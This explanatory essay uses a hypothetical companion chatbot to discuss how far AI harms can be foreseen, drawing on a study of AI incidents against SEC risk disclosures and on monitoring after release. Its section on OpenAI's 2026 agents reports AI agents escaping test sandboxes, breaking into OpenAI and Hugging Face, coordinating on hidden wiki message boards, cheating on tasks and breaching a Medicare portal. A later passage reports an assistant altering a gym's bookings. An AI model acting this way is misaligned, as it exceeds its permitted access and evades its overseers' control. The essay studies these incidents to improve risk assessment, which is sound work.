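| **Immediate interests:** they want one result so much that they ignore the others | Evening notifications bring users back, so nobody asks what they do to sleep |
| **Basic values:** a principle requires an action whatever its results | The founders delete every conversation at once to protect privacy, so they can't find out whether the chatbot harms anyone |
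| **Predictions that change what they predict** | The company announces that fewer crises will end badly, and reassured relatives check on users less often |

Workshops help most with ignorance and error. AI help can add ideas, as Govers and colleagues found, but it can't supply findings that would take a ten-year study to produce. Interests and values are harder to correct from inside a company, which is another reason to involve an outside reviewer. Even if the team estimated everything correctly, publishing a prediction can make it fail by changing the behaviour it was based on.

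### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Before launch, the chatbot's makers could remove its memory in an afternoon. If they discover three years later that memory deepens users' dependence, removing it would take away a companion that thousands of people rely on.

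Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. The makers could set memories to expire after a month unless the user saves them, and refuse a university contract that guarantees the same features for ten years.

The dilemma is milder for software than for a motorway because software is easier to change after release. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. But an update can't change people's habits so quickly. For example, it won't bring two friends back together if they have stopped confiding in each other because one of them has a chatbot.

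### What companies disclosed before 1,901 incidents

Companies rarely publish their impact assessments, so outsiders can't easily check which harms they foresaw. Allmendinger and colleagues instead used the filings that listed companies make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In these filings, companies must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements.

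The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two-thirds came from an OECD monitor that groups news reports, and the rest from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, whose editors select incidents. The researchers also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, gave each incident one of the 24 risk types in the repository by Slattery and colleagues and labelled passages in the filings with the same types. A second model recoded samples of both. An incident counted as disclosed beforehand if its risk type appeared in the company's reports in force at the time. The researchers then checked the company's next report. Only 1,901 incidents had suitable filings from both before and after.

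| When the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as false answers and driver-assistance errors. They disclosed those of only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the information people share, and concentration of power. The more widely a harm spread, the less often companies disclosed it. They left out 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society.

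The researchers argue that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. A person whose data leaks can sue, but hardly anyone can sue over a general loss of trust in the news. The study can't confirm this explanation because it measured disclosures, not costs. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though. Companies had disclosed 1% of social system harms beforehand, compared with 29% when the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year.

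Companies had not disclosed the risk beforehand in more than half of the incidents of "overreliance and unsafe use", the category that covers emotional dependence. Tesla described such risks for its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap left them largely undisclosed for their chatbots. Companies that used someone else's system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in only 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that supplied the system. A university that offers the chatbot therefore may not notice what the provider overlooked.

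The share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This could reflect better foresight or just longer lists of disclosed risks. Companies began disclosing a new risk type on 972 occasions, 94% of them in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% of these new disclosures came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Companies seem to have responded more to the general discussion of AI than to their own experience.

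Companies also rarely updated a warning after it came true. In 88% of the cases where a company disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, the company left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that kind of risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

### Intended use, misuse and missing incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues coded whether each harm arose from intended use or misuse, but they don't report the shares. Their closest figure is for the risk category "malicious actors and misuse", which makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the subset of 1,901. The share is lower in the subset partly because many incidents in this category involve no identifiable company, as when an unknown scammer uses a fake voice. MIT's overview of reported incidents similarly tags about half as intentionally caused.

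Neither figure shows how often products cause harm when people use them as intended, because malicious use and misuse aren't always the same. An app sold for making fake nude pictures has a malicious purpose even when customers follow the instructions.

Incident databases depend on media coverage, so they overrepresent newsworthy harms and large companies from English-speaking countries. They seem to underrepresent harms during development. MIT classifies only 2% of reported incidents as occurring before deployment, compared with 13% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded. This may be because journalists report less on exhausted data labellers than on angry customers.

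The comparison with filings has limits. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The matching was also generous, counting Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" as disclosure of an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations.

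A company may have foreseen a harm but not disclosed it because it decided investors wouldn't care. The study is therefore better evidence of which harms companies acknowledge publicly than of which ones they failed to foresee.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

Some effects seem too strange for anyone to list in advance. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model that the company never intended to release.

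OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they left notes for one another in a shared software service and divided up the work. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they continued because a public description of the test suggested that the answer alone wouldn't count. OpenAI's version had no such rule, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

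An assessment of the model's release would have missed this harm, which occurred during testing. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. A team should therefore assess its tests as well as its product, particularly if a test requires switching guardrails off.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Australian officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

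Outsiders found some of the other cases. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, after Reuters reported on a German site (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes further unauthorised actions that independent researchers traced to agents apparently built by OpenAI.

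OpenAI then published six incidents under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). It disclosed four more in October. OpenAI rated two of those "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

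### Unforeseeable or merely unlisted?

Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how specifically someone describes it. "AI may behave unexpectedly" applies to every incident but is too vague to help prevent any of them. No team would have written "an agent will open non-public files on a Medicare portal in June" before release. A useful entry in a risk assessment is specific enough to suggest a guardrail, such as "an agent looking for data may enter parts of a website that are closed to the public".

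By that standard, the Medicare breach was foreseeable. For a risk report covering February and March 2026, the research organisation METR had started collecting cases of agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now contains 44. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had listed the risk for this kind of task, but if it had, the guardrail failed or was missing.

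The Hugging Face incident is a harder case. OpenAI had clearly foreseen that agents might go online during tests, since it had built controls to stop them. It also notes that researchers have known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. The cooperation between separate agents is the part most likely to have been unforeseeable. The repository by Slattery and colleagues has a category for harm caused by interacting agents, but that alone would hardly have led anyone to inspect a service for installing software.

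By late May, however, the cooperation was no longer unforeseen, because an internal team at OpenAI had observed agents using the message board and getting disallowed internet access. The leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They had the service rebuilt and the tests resumed, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. By then the problem was that a warning hadn't reached the people who could stop the tests, which a longer list of risks would not have fixed.

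OpenAI's explanation supports this reading. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers want, "largely as a research question". The risk was listed as something to study and publish on, so someone reading the list might not have thought to warn a government health department.

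OpenAI reviewed its training records using monitoring that it had improved with knowledge of the incident, so the same signs may have been much harder to see in May. Other organisations had similar trouble. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes 17 unsanctioned actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded during its own cyber tests, 15 of them by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In a separate case, Anthropic told Claude in the instructions for a hacking exercise that there was no internet access, and set no limits on what Claude could access. Claude treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. A written limit would have been a simple guardrail, although it might not have been enough.

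A smaller incident in Australia is closer to what the chatbot's makers might face. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The Australian government's cyber security agency said it had already warned in its guidance about agents that complete tasks through loopholes (ASD, 2026). Before release, few teams would have listed losing a place on a waiting list as a possible effect, but many could have asked whether the assistant could change other customers' bookings.

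A team can address effects that no workshop will foresee by limiting what an agent has access to. The list of things it can access is much shorter than the list of everything it might do. If a chatbot can reach a user's messages, contacts and bank account, its makers can limit its access to each one without predicting that it will write to the user's ex-partner.

### Who chooses the risks

Critics of risk assessment object that a list of risks reflects the people who wrote it, and the securities filings are a good example. Alphabet committed in its AI principles to proceed only where the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks, yet it had not disclosed any of the social system harms in its incidents before they occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies present the benefits of AI as shared with society but use their filings to disclose the risks to investors.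 This difference needn't reflect bad faith, since the filings exist to inform investors, but it shows how much the purpose of a list determines what goes on it.

Researchers' choice of categories also affects the results. When they used 24 risk types, they found that companies had never disclosed 98% of social system harms. When they grouped the types into seven broad domains, the figure fell to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as disclosure of damage to public information. It was 33% if any mention of an AI harm counted. Someone who wanted companies to look better could choose the broad domains and give a respectable reason.

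Defenders of structured methods can reply that somebody always chooses, and that a written method lets others see how they chose. The three percentages are a good argument for this view. Allmendinger and colleagues published their data and coding instructions, so a critic can regroup the harms and recount them.

The reply is more convincing for listed risks than for missing ones, because readers can dispute a severity rating of 2 but have nothing to dispute when the whole row is missing. An empty field is easier to notice, as the inventories of American agencies showed, but only if someone has already decided to include the field. The chatbot's makers could state at the top of their list who contributed to it and which affected groups they didn't ask. A user's sister could then see that no relatives took part and guess what they might have added.

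### What monitoring after release can repair

On its alignment blog, OpenAI acknowledges that some "unknown unknowns" appear only in the full variety of real use. It describes a method in which AI models review real conversations for signs that a reply didn't help, including reactions users may not be aware of having. The companion chatbot's makers could use this method to find replies that left people confused or hurt.

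The method would probably work less well for detecting dependence. Someone who enjoys every reply and talks until 3 a.m. shows few signs of dissatisfaction, and people outside the conversation show none. The company would therefore also need to survey former users and relatives, and give outsiders a way to complain.

Monitoring is also slow to detect rare harms. Suppose an update doubles the number of badly handled crises from 20 to 40 a year, so the monthly average rises from about 1.7 to 3.3. If the company investigated whenever a month had four or more, it would miss the increase in about 57% of months after the update and have a false alarm in about 9% of months before it.

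Near misses are more common than actual harms and therefore more informative. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. Under that definition, the company would record every crisis message it finds that the detector missed, including those from users who turned out to be safe. But someone has to read private conversations to find these messages, and the founders who delete everything have made that impossible.

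Waiting for outsiders to notice a problem takes even longer. The date recorded in the databases was a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates. At 20 badly handled crises a year, about six would occur in that time.

Publicity can lead companies to fix problems. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also describe Snap adding safeguards to its chatbot, and Meta shutting down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. They attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to authorities but doesn't require them to tell the public, so competitors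 and users may not learn from those incidents.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for its tests, more limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. These measures may prevent another break-in, but they can't undo the access to Hugging Face's private data. The chatbot's makers would face the same limits:

| What monitoring finds | What the company can repair | What comes too late |
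|---|---|---|
| An update makes the replies colder | It restores the old version | Comfort for users who felt deserted that week |
| The crisis detector misses slang | It retrains the detector | Help for users whose messages it has already missed |
| Heavy users become dependent | It adds limits and helps users cut down | Friendships that ended in the meantime |
| The chatbot writes to an ex-partner | It switches the feature off | Keeping the message from her |

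A small first release reduces the number of people harmed before the company learns about a problem. If 5% of users become dependent within a year, starting with 1,000 users instead of 100,000 means 50 dependent people instead of 5,000. But at the estimated rate of 20 badly handled crises per 100,000 users, there is only a one-in-five chance of seeing even one among 1,000 users in that year, so the crisis guardrails still have to be in place before launch.
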